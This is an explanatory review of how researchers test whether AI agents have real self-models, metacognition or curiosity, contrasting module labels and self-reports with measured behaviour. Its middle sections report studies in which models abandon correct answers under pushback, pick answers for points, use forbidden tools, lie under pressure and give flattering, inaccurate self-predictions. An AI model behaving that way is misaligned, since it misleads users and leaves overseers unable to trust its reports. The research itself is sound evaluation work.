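# Testing whether an AI agent has a working self-model or curiosity

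## What a self-model and curiosity are, and when the words are only labels

An AI agent's self-model is information inside the agent about its own abilities, states or tendencies, which it can use to predict or guide what it does. Curiosity is choosing actions for what the agent is likely to learn from them, beyond any reward they bring. Developers now give these names to parts of AI agents, and language models produce sentences such as "I am curious about this". Such a name or sentence may or may not correspond to something that works inside the system, and researchers have begun to build tests to find out whether it does.

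A language model takes a stretch of text, called its context, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces sentences by repeating this step. Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same while people use the model. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in use as a fixed map from context to next-token probabilities, so new observations change the map's input but not the map itself. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights.

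A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, a program that puts instructions and notes into the context, carries out the actions the model's output requests (such as a web search or a line of code), adds the results and runs the model again. OpenClaw, a community-built scaffold that works with any language model, keeps its notes in plain text files. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes two of them: SOUL.md, which holds the agent's characteristics, and IDENTITY.md, which covers how the agent appears to the world. Information about an agent can therefore be in a file that its owner can open. It can also be in the model's weights and activations, where nobody has labeled it, so a system with no component called "self-model" may still have one.

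### What the terms mean

A driver who sets out an hour earlier because she knows she sees badly at dusk is using a self-model. *AerialClaw* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives drones controlled by a language model something comparable, so far in simulation. At startup, its scaffold checks which sensors and flight software are active and writes a document called BODY.md that lists the sensors, flight limits and available skills. This document is included in the context the model uses to choose the drone's next action. If the camera is removed and the system restarted, the camera should disappear from the list.

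Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them. A student does both when she closes the book, finds that she cannot reproduce a proof, and rereads the chapter. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which an AI system faced with conflicting evidence or missing patient data answers "I don't know" and sends the case to a clinician. If the system had computed a low chance of being right but answered anyway, it would have monitored its cognition without using the result to control it. A self-model can cover anything about the agent, including its battery, whereas metacognition concerns only its cognitive processes.

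An agent might show curiosity when choosing between two commands that would finish a job equally well. If it can already predict what one will return but would learn something from the other, it runs the one it would learn from. Amayuelas and colleagues propose this kind of preference as a behavioural test, within a set of five conditions for curious agents. An agent that chose at random would sometimes learn just as much, but it wouldn't have chosen the command in order to learn.

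### Wishful mnemonics

The worry that such words overstate what programs do is fifty years old. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized colleagues for naming pieces of code after the human abilities they hoped to reproduce. He called these names wishful mnemonics, and gave the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Using that name assumes what the researcher has to show, that the loop understands something. McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it implements some part of understanding.

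*Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes another of his cases, a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between the labels HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program runs, but the program no longer looks as if it knows anything about happiness.

The renaming trick needs an adjustment for language-model agents. In McDermott's programs, names had no effect on what the program did. A modern scaffold may feed file names and headings into the context as text, where they can alter the output. A model that has learned from human writing may well produce more self-examining prose under the heading "self-model" than under "G0034". Renaming therefore tests whether the word itself affects behaviour, provided the contents stay the same.

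Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, took up McDermott's complaint. She argued that these words mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their systems, even though the experts know the words are shorthand. DeepMind's scientists, for example, know that their Go program AlphaGo has no goals in the human sense. Mitchell also extended the complaint from programs to the tests that researchers run on them.

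### Where a label can stand in for a capacity

The words "self-model" and "curiosity" can appear in the name of a software module, in the model's own output, or in the title of a test even when the agent lacks the capacity they name.

*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent with a Self-Model, a Meta-Cognitive Monitor and a drive called Curiosity. The module called Self-Model is a property dictionary, a list of entries with values. In the prototype it holds five creed sentences that never change and a list of capabilities that the agent can extend. After one task the agent added "OCR API proficiency", meaning skill at extracting text from scans. In an episode the paper prints under the heading of curiosity, the agent received a signal that the user was reading documentation, searched for "Reinforcement learning" and saved a summary with a link. The reason in its log, that sharing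 knowledge empowers users, describes helpfulness, and the printed log contains no comparison of what different searches would teach the agent.

Sophia is not the only example. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) uses "reflexive metacognition" in its subtitle for a loop in which the agent's written comments on its own behaviour adjust a table of probabilities for moving from one behavioural state to another. The name does not show whether the loop does what metacognition does. Liu and colleagues found no clear definition of metacognition for language models, and report that many papers use the word for simply reviewing and revising an answer. Amayuelas and colleagues make a similar point about training methods that reward a model with a "curiosity" bonus for producing text that it rates as improbable. The bonus depends on how varied the output is, not on whether the agent has learned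 anything about its surroundings.

File names can be misleading in the same way. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's SOUL.md sets out the agent's persona, tone and behavioural boundaries, and IDENTITY.md holds its name, a self-description and an emoji. The scaffold puts both files into the model's context on every turn, so they can affect what the agent does. But a persona and a name give the model no information about which tasks it can do.

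A model's own words can also be labels. A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, including a stated confidence such as "I am 90% sure". Recent models also produce text before an answer, which is similar to a self-report and which companies call reasoning or thinking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued that these names are wishful and have little evidence behind them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the group replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Researchers at New York University got strings of dots to work in place of readable steps.

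Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes some of the criticism. He told the magazine that one set of critical results, from Apple, came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that findings on smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones. No one in the article denies that the models solve hard problems, but they still disagree about whether text that reads like the record of a process actually records one.

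Mitchell adds that the names of tests can mislead too. She lists well-known benchmarks named for question answering, reading comprehension or general language understanding. Many of them contain statistical regularities in the questions that let a machine answer correctly without the skill in the name. When machines overtook the human scores, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. A "curiosity benchmark" that counted how many different pages an agent opens would also reward agents that lack the skill, since a program that clicks at random would do well.

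*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance, which is a score on a particular set of tasks, from capability, which is a hidden property that an evaluator infers from scores. That inference is only as good as the evidence that the test measures what its title claims, which psychologists call construct validity. A test that is valid for one kind of subject may not be valid for another. Burden notes that a dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read. A curiosity questionnaire designed for humans can also overestimate a language model, which was trained on many descriptions of curious people and can easily fill in the answers.

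### Four requirements for a working capacity

A self-model, a metacognitive process or a drive toward curiosity is a functioning capacity, and more than a label, when it meets four requirements:

1. It carries accurate information about its object. For a self-model the object is the agent; for metacognition it is the agent's current thinking; for curiosity it is what the agent could still learn from each available action.
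2. It updates when that object changes.
3. It influences behaviour.
4. Simpler explanations do not account for the result.

Meeting all four requirements would not settle whether a system has experiences, because they concern what the system does with information.

Each can fail while the others hold. Suppose a firm runs an agent that reads scanned invoices. The agent has a file called "self_model" that contains only the share of invoices it reads correctly. Whenever that share is under 80%, the agent should ask a person to check its work.

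The figure is inaccurate if the agent calculates it by marking its own answers and misses many of its mistakes. The file then shows 95% when the true rate is 75%, and 85% when the true rate is 65%. The figure still rises and falls with the true rate, and the agent still acts on it, but it is always twenty points too high, so the agent doesn't ask anyone to check its answers.

Or suppose a developer measured the rate properly in March, found 90% and typed it into the file. In April the firm switched to a worse text-recognition tool, and the true rate dropped to 60%. The file still shows 90%, and the agent still relies on it. A tester who checked only in March would have found nothing wrong.

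Influence is missing if a script measures the rate every night and saves the correct number to a file, but the scaffold never copies that file into the model's context. Deleting the file would not change the agent's behavior.

In the fourth failure, which is harder to spot, the figure about this particular agent is right and current but helps no more than a general reminder would. When a tester removes the file, the agent asks for fewer checks and makes more errors, as would be expected with a working self-model. But when the tester replaces the file with a general page warning that AI agents often misread scanned invoices and should ask for help, errors fall just as far as they did with the original file. The replacement page is a control, a comparison condition that shows what score an agent can reach without the capacity under test.

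The same distinctions apply to published systems. *AerialClaw* writes BODY.md at startup, which accounts for changes between flights. If a camera fails in the air, the agent has to learn of it some other way, for instance from a status query. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenClaw agents that varied only SOUL.md and kept the other files and the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same. This design provides good evidence of influence, because a difference in behaviour cannot come from a difference between models. It does not test accuracy, because SOUL.md holds a persona, and an invented persona can steer an agent as well as a true description can.

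A specification can also include some of the requirements. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) requires the agent to consult its self-model before acting and lets it update the self-model afterwards only from evidence with a traceable source. The paper adds that the self-model "is not trusted merely because the language model generated it". That rule is sensible, but tests still have to measure whether a running agent follows it and benefits from doing so.

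Sophia shows why the fourth requirement matters. Sun and colleagues report that the agent's first-attempt success on tasks of more than eight steps rose from 20% to 60% over 36 hours, and they credit the agent's refinement of its Self-Model. But the agent also stored its successful solutions and retrieved them for similar problems, and they credit this memory with cutting the reasoning steps on recurring problems by about 80%. The memory alone might explain the rise in success. Removing the Self-Model while keeping the memory would help show whether the Self-Model contributed. Sun and colleagues call their run exploratory and leave systematic ablations, experiments that disable one component at a time, to later work.

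How much a failure proves depends on where the capacity is supposed to be. If the relevant parts can be inspected, as in a scaffold's files and code, Amayuelas and colleagues will conclude from the design alone that a system fails one of their conditions for curiosity. If the computation might be happening inside the network, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated it.

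## Why a model's description of itself is weak evidence

If a self-model is stored in a network's weights, it can't be read like a file, and the easiest way to look for it is to ask the model about itself. But a model can give a fluent, stable and even correct answer without using any information specific to itself.

### Where the words come from

Language models learn from text in which people report what they want and feel, and researchers discuss whether machines could want or feel anything. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that a model can produce "I want a glass of water" by imitating such text. Developers then train models on human ratings of their answers, and the raters may reward or discourage particular statements about what the model is. Perez and Long concluded that nobody should treat the self-reports of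 2023 models as evidence about their internal states.

Role-play also makes self-descriptions unreliable. A scaffold may instruct the model to be a cheerful tutor, and the model then describes the tutor in the first person. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) therefore counts a self-report as evidence only if its "I" refers to the system that produced it. The paper predicts that base models, which have learned only to continue text, will fail this condition. With released models, the problem is more often that their self-descriptions change with the framing of the question and so don't form a single consistent account. Some of this variation comes from models agreeing with the user. A question like "You must get frustrated sometimes?" suggests its own answer, and training on human ratings tends to favour replies that users like.

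Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, found a mismatch of this kind in a working product. Their companion agent, Lita, chatted with nine colleagues for about a month and kept notes on each user, along with a first-person narrative of how it was changing. When a new note resembled an old one, the program was supposed to merge them and raise its confidence in the observation. But it compared notes by splitting them at spaces, which written Japanese doesn't put between words, so it never merged any, and the narrative still described growth. Only one of the nine users agreed with a statement, condensed from that narrative, that Lita was changing and growing through conversations. They were less sceptical about its grasp of their interests, which they rated at the midpoint of the scale, although the store behind it had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Users could judge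 Lita's style from its messages but couldn't see its memory code.

### People explain themselves plausibly too

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise a study in which researchers asked passers-by to judge the quality of several pieces of clothing laid out in a row. The researchers randomised the order, but people still chose the right-most item far more often than chance would predict. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no and gave some other reason.

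*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the study and reviews many similar experiments. In one, by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what causes what. People whose choice of garment was influenced by its place on a table cite the fabric instead, because that seems a plausible reason. When the real cause is noticeable and plausible, people can reach the right answer using the same theory. A correct explanation therefore doesn't show that the person observed the process.

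Researchers still dispute how far this goes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics' conclusions from the best-known case, a choice between stockings, rest on the wrong target for introspection. For testing AI systems, the dispute matters less than the method it suggests, which is to ask the same question about somebody else. If a self-report comes from a general theory, that theory should be just as accurate for the other person.

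### Predictions against measured behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied this idea to language models on a large scale. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models did certain things, asked the models to predict those rates, and then asked the same questions without referring to the model itself.

Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, knowledge, sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer under pushback), reward hacking (here, picking an answer the model treats as wrong because it scores more points), use of forbidden tools, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The other two measured how an airline-service agent handles requests that its policy forbids. The twelve model entries came from nine models. Six were small or mid-sized, and the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each had two entries,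 one with reasoning on and one with it off.

In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many academic subjects, and after each answer a simulated user insists on a different option. The measured rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. Blandfort and Pawar then ask Llama how often it would change its answer in 100 situations like this, and it gives 0% for every subject. In the subject they use as an illustration, it also gives 0% for "a capable AI assistant". Next they show it the exact questions with the pushback and ask for a prediction on each one. Those predictions correlate with the measured rates at +0.20, where 0 means no relationship and +1 a perfect linear one. The average rate at which the other models gave in on each subject correlates more strongly with Llama's measured rates, at +0.37.

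A rate from 20 questions is uncertain, so even a perfect predictor would score below +1. Blandfort and Pawar used simulations to estimate how high such a predictor could score for each model on each evaluation, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped the combinations of model and evaluation where noise outweighed signal or behaviour never varied. A low score in those cases might only have meant that there was nothing to predict. They also wrote down their thirteen main claims before scoring the final test set. Nine held exactly as written and one held in part.

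The average correlations across all evaluations were as follows.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The middle column shows the generic-subject control, in which the same question, with the same information, is about AI assistants in general instead of the model itself. When the exact items were shown, the control did as well as the question about the model itself, but not reliably better (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to +0.03). The right-hand column is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it averages the answers of several models. Averaging cancels some individual errors, which could raise the score by itself.

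One objection to the generic-subject control is that a model might predict what AI agents do by working out what it would do itself, so the generic answer would contain information about that model. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this in preliminary data on knowledge questions. When a model predicted the scores of another, named model, its predictions fitted its own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). So they also checked whose behaviour the first-person answers fitted best. On the final test set, a model's answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25. This comparison is between individual models, with no averaging of answers, and it shows that very little in the answers is specific to the model giving them.

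Models predicted their own behavior better when given their track records, but an outside model did better still with the same records. Models that saw their measured rates on other conditions scored +0.19 when predicting the remaining ones, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, scored +0.28. Part of that gap could come from Sonnet 4 being better at interpreting the records. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the records of all six, and no model gained an advantage from reading its own.

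#### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, changes its estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, estimates made from a description alone were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself. The gap was 9 points when the model could see the exact items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised the estimate, so the models weren't simply giving low numbers whenever they were asked about themselves. On the tool-misuse evaluation, every model answered that it would never misuse tools, and the first-person estimates were on average 42 points below the measured rates.

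"Flattering" here means relative to answers to the generic question, which can be less accurate. On reward hacking, the generic estimates were 31 points too high, while the first-person ones were 2 points too low. An evaluator who replaced every "you" with "AI agents in general" would remove the self-serving shift but sometimes add a larger error in the other direction. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes their data and doesn't confirm a prediction.

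#### When a null result says little

Suppose all models do badly at abstract algebra and well at geography. A model that predicts this about itself hasn't shown self-knowledge, and even a perfect self-model could hardly predict the model's scores better than the average of its peers' scores would. An evaluator who finds no self-knowledge on such a test therefore has almost no evidence that the model lacks it.

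Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates is specific to that model. This share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 98% of *c*, the share is 0.04, which is roughly their figure for knowledge questions. The share is about 0.10 for reward hacking and about 0.97 for policy violations by the airline agent.

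The airline result rests on only seven test conditions, though, and the model saw only the opening of a long interaction, so a poor prediction may reflect how hard the rest was to foresee. The demographic-bias evaluation seems the fairest test of the nine, because about three quarters of its variation was specific to the model and the model could see everything that defined each condition. The first-person and generic questions both scored +0.26 on that evaluation.

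A small effect does favour self-reports. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, first-person predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour, most of it from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. They note that careful reading of the items could produce this correlation without any self-knowledge. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-reports from the three frontier models correlated with behaviour only 0.02 more strongly than those from smaller models, though the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to exclude a modest improvement.

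### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Broad questions may be part of the problem. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that many earlier studies used the Big Five, a questionnaire about general traits such as agreeableness, which predicts specific actions weakly even in people. They compared it with questions about one action in one setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. These questions come from the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts people's actions considerably better than the Big Five does.

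One study tested 11 models on four tasks. For each model, it varied the sampling settings, the system prompt and the policy that the questions described, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed with its stated intentions and attitudes. *Strangers to Themselves* instead tests whether one model can tell the situations where it behaves badly from those where it behaves well. Big Five personality scores did not predict behaviour. When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, however, the questions about specific intentions and attitudes predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The correlation was +0.47 for sycophancy and +0.67 for honesty, measured by how models stated and revised their confidence.

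Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The agreement between self-report and behaviour fell only to +0.53 for honesty, but to −0.07 for sycophancy. Self-reports on sycophancy stayed fairly consistent between conversations (+0.59), but the behaviour did not (−0.02). The most likely explanation, which they also give, is that the earlier answers steered the behaviour while they remained in the context. So a high score within one conversation doesn't necessarily show that the report described an existing tendency, because the report may have influenced the action.

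Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across conversations when all tasks were pooled. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. On a test of implicit bias, the relationship was stable but reversed, so the more strongly a model stated an intention to categorise without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. Detailed personas made the models' self-reports more consistent but did not make their behaviour match.

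The honesty result is evidence that some self-reports carry information beyond the conversation they appear in. But the two conversations shared a system prompt and sampling settings, which could have affected both the report and the behaviour. In that case, the report would help predict the behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the model had used information about itself.

Perez and Long propose to address this problem by training models on many kinds of questions about themselves whose answers the trainers already know, then testing them on kinds of questions left out of training. A model that does well on those may have learned a general way of reading its own states. They also want evaluators to check that a model's reports are consistent across contexts and between similar models, hold up against contrary evidence, and depend on internal states plausibly related to what the reports describe.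 Their larger aim is to learn about states such as pain, but the method applies just as well to abilities and tendencies. They say they are not confident that it will work.

The limited evidence on this comes from narrower experiments. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so a model partly learned to describe how it behaved before. The improvement didn't carry over to other evaluations. These results count against training on behavioural records in a single round, but they don't test the much broader mix of questions that Perez and Long had in mind.

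*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is more encouraging. In a simple artificial setting, researchers trained models to make decisions without training them to describe those decisions, and faithful self-reports emerged anyway. By disabling layers of the network, they found that the faithful models held information about their preferences in the same place as the apparent mechanism for reporting them. This is close to what Perez and Long asked for, because it provides evidence about whether a report and a behaviour share a cause without anyone having to judge the report's content. So far the result covers one model family with very simple preferences, and the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones.

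### Reports that follow the prompt

Even an accurate report may be accurate because of the surrounding text. Konrad tested for this by keeping the relevant internal state fixed and changing the examples in the prompt (*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026).

The experiment uses concept injection, adding a vector that stands for a concept to a model's activations while it runs. Konrad recorded how three small open models answered introspective questions under separate injections of joy, anger, fear and calm. Konrad then asked the same models, with nothing injected, to report how they would answer under a named injection, such as joy. Some prompts included sample answers that actually came from a different injection, such as anger. In that case, the score is the report's word overlap with the anger answers minus its overlap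 with the joy answers, so a report that still reflects the joy injection should score below zero.

Without examples, the three models scored between −0.025 and −0.012. With four misleading examples, the scores rose to +0.030 (Qwen), +0.044 (Gemma) and +0.114 (Llama), which is closer to the wrong emotion than to the right one. This shift disappeared when the models first had to state correctly which emotion the examples belonged to. It returned in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen, when the prompt made them attribute the examples to the wrong emotion.

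These numbers are small, and the baseline matters as much as the shift. Reports at −0.02 were hardly tied to the named emotion to begin with, at least as measured by word overlap, whereas answers produced under the actual injection scored between −0.75 and −0.96. A model with nothing injected also has no such state to read, so the experiment is better evidence of how models guess from a prompt than of introspection. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* makes a stronger theoretical argument. For any pattern of reports that an evaluator sees under one fixed intervention, a mechanism that reads only the prompt could produce the same pattern. More data of the same kind can't distinguish that mechanism from one that reads the internal state, so the evaluator has to change the internal state and the prompt independently and see which one the reports follow.

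In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself is complete enough for another model to use. (A quine is a program that prints its own source code.) They had ten models describe themselves, put each description into the prompts of other models, and compared the models' choices on 110 either-or questions, such as whether a headline should have a memorable rounded figure or the awkward exact one. Their fidelity score is 1 when two models make identical choices. A second run of the same model scores 0.979, and two unrelated models score about 0.89 without any description, so a perfect description could raise the score by about 0.09.

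On average, the self-descriptions added nothing at any length from 100 to 2,000 words. In one pairing, GLM-4.5-Air's similarity to DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after it read DeepSeek-V3's description of itself. The receiving models could follow such instructions, since a plain list of the describing model's 110 answers brought their similarity to between 0.955 and 0.960.

Poor self-knowledge is not necessarily the whole explanation. Babu and colleagues also had models write descriptions from records of the author's actual choices, and those didn't help either, so a page of prose may be a poor way to convey so many particular preferences. Prose can work when someone has specified the preferences beforehand. When a written policy assigned preferences to a model, the model's self-description raised fidelity in other models by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy itself (0.198). This may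 be because a model with the policy in its context can paraphrase it. Assigned personas are therefore an easy case, and success with them is weak evidence about whether a model can describe tendencies that came from training.

Models also behaved less like themselves after reading their own descriptions. Fidelity fell from 0.979 to 0.918, somewhat more than it did after unrelated text of similar length. If a model's self-description is stored in a file that the scaffold loads on every turn, it will probably affect the agent's behaviour, but it won't necessarily make the agent act more as described.

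### Controls for a claim based on self-report

Suppose the invoice-reading agent from the earlier example reports that it makes more mistakes on handwritten invoices than on typed ones. An evaluator would need to do several things before counting this as evidence of a self-model.

1. **Measure the behaviour.** The evaluator needs the agent's real error rates on both kinds of invoice, from enough samples to tell them apart.
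2. **Ask about AI agents in general.** Handwriting is hard for most systems, so the generic answer will probably be just as accurate, and the report then shows only general knowledge. A report that the agent does worst on typed invoices from one supplier would be a much better test if most agents find those easy.
3. **Compare with other agents.** The report should fit this agent's errors better than it fits theirs, and better than their reports about themselves fit this agent.
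4. **Give the same records to an outsider.** If another model predicts the errors equally well from the agent's logs, the useful information is in the logs. The agent may still have a working self-model, since looking up one's own record is a perfectly good way to have one, but it has no privileged access, meaning a source of information that an equally informed observer lacks.
5. **Separate the report from the task.** The agent should read the invoices in a new conversation, where its earlier answer cannot steer it.
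6. **Vary the wording and the examples.** If the report changes when the evaluator puts another agent's answers in the prompt, while the agent itself stays the same, the prompt is supplying the content.
7. **Measure again after any training.** An agent that has learned to describe its errors may no longer make the same ones.
8. **Look for a common cause.** In a scaffold, the evaluator can read the code and logs, as Ikeda and Ishikawa did, to see whether the mechanism behind the claim ever ran. Inside a network, the evaluator can disable the components that hold the information and see whether the report and the behaviour change together.

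## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A model's prediction of its output on one prompt is easier to check than its estimate of how often it gives in to pushback, which has to sum up many situations. An evaluator runs the model on the prompt, often several times, and records what it does. In a separate conversation, where the model can't see that record, the evaluator shows it the same prompt and asks it to predict something about its answer, such as whether it would be an even number. The score measures how well the prediction matches the record.

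### Nine kinds of prediction

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) builds a benchmark from nine tasks of this type. It counts any accurate prediction as self-modelling, whether it comes from the model's internal states, from clues in the prompt or from general knowledge of how language models behave. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark without having a self-model in the sense used here.

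| Task | What the model has to predict or produce | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flip decision | Whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| Flip rate | How likely the edit is to change its answer | Number from 0 to 1 |
| Output prediction | Its full output for a prompt | Free text |
| Self-accuracy | How likely it is to answer a question correctly | Number from 0 to 1 |
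| Confidence recall | The confidence it stated when it answered a prompt earlier | Number from 0 to 1 |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | Multiple choice |
| Component attribution | Which part of the prompt affects its output most when removed | Multiple choice |
| Edit proposal | An edit that would change its answer | Free text |
| Feature rate | How often its output would have a certain feature, such as a loop in a program | Number from 0 to 1 |

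The prompts come from four public datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises), WildGuardTest (harmful and harmless requests) and BBQ (questions that invite social stereotypes). Each run uses 25 examples from each dataset, and the main scores average five runs. Most of the edits are short insertions, such as a false hint that the correct answer is 42.

### The skill score

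Suppose an edit changes, or "flips", a model's answer on 5 prompts out of 100. If the model always predicts "no flip", it gets a raw score of 0.95 without distinguishing between prompts. If a second model's answers flip on half the prompts, the same strategy scores only 0.50. The second model could predict its flips fairly well and score 0.80, but it would still look worse than the first.

Zeng and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which ignores the individual prompt and uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour:

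skill = raw score − dummy predictor's score

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, the dummy predictor always predicts the most common outcome. In the 5% example it also scores 0.95, so the model's skill is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The other model's skill is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

When the answer is a number, the raw score is 1 − (*r* − *g*)², where *r* is the model's prediction and *g* is the measured rate. The dummy predictor always gives the average rate. In one programming exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 0.92 chance that its code would call certain built-in functions. Only one of five samples did, so the raw score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

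This baseline is hard to beat because the dummy predictor uses the true average of the model's behaviour, which the model has to guess. A model that ranks its prompts correctly but overestimates every probability can have negative skill. But for the two free-text tasks, Zeng and colleagues set the baseline to zero, so any success counts as skill.

### A wrong prediction about a maths problem

In one GSM8K problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset was 497 pounds. With the note in the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. In a separate conversation, both models predicted that the note would not change their answer, saying they would calculate from the stated relationship and disregard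 the wrong figure.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and gave the same reason. It switched to 622 in only 3 of 10 runs, so its most common answer didn't change and its prediction counts as correct. But all three models made this prediction, so it can't reflect anything specific to one of them. They all described what a careful solver should do with a contradictory note, and Opus happened to behave that way more often.

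Opus made the opposite mistake on a jigsaw puzzle problem. The prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested, and Opus predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer more than removing any other part. But it had ignored the instruction in all five samples. Removing the requirement to convert minutes into hours changed the answer every time.

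### What the scores show

Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at +0.147 on a scale from −1 to +1. The rankings didn't follow general ability. For instance, some small and mid-sized models had more skill on flip decisions than several stronger ones.

Even +0.147 probably overstates how much information the models have about themselves. Zeng and colleagues note that output prediction and edit proposal, the two tasks with a baseline of zero, dominate the average for the models they ran on their own hardware, which include DeepSeek-V3.1. A model can do well on both tasks with little such information. For example, if it usually solves maths problems correctly, it can predict its answer by solving the problem, and it can change its answer by changing a number in the question.

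Zeng and colleagues also trained three smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each model when its prediction matched its measured behaviour. The training prompts came from roughly 100 other datasets. The table shows average skill before and after training on a mixture of all the tasks. The last two columns average the published task scores separately for the two free-text tasks and the other seven.

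| Model | All nine tasks | Two free-text tasks | Other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 → +0.092 | +0.33 → +0.41 | −0.10 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 → +0.120 | +0.53 → +0.54 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 → +0.127 | +0.46 → +0.57 | −0.03 → 0.00 |

Training improved all three models, but on the seven tasks with a real baseline it only brought them level with the dummy predictor on average. Results were better on some tasks. Llama's skill at choosing the most disruptive of three edits rose from −0.06 to +0.11, and GPT-OSS-20B's skill at finding the most influential part of a prompt rose from +0.03 to +0.10.

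Part of the gain came from formatting. The benchmark gives the worst possible score to any answer the scoring program can't read, and training made readable answers more common. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 38% of the improvement in GPT-OSS-20B's raw score, 45% of Llama's and 88% of Qwen's, although Qwen improved least overall.

Training on one task often improved performance on others, so the models learned something more general than how to answer one kind of question. What they learned could still be knowledge of how prompts affect language models in general.

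### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching how they behave, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives as an example of privileged access. To test whether a model has anything similar, its predictions of its own behaviour have to be compared with those of another capable model that has learned about the same behaviour. Comparing them with a dummy predictor's can't show this.

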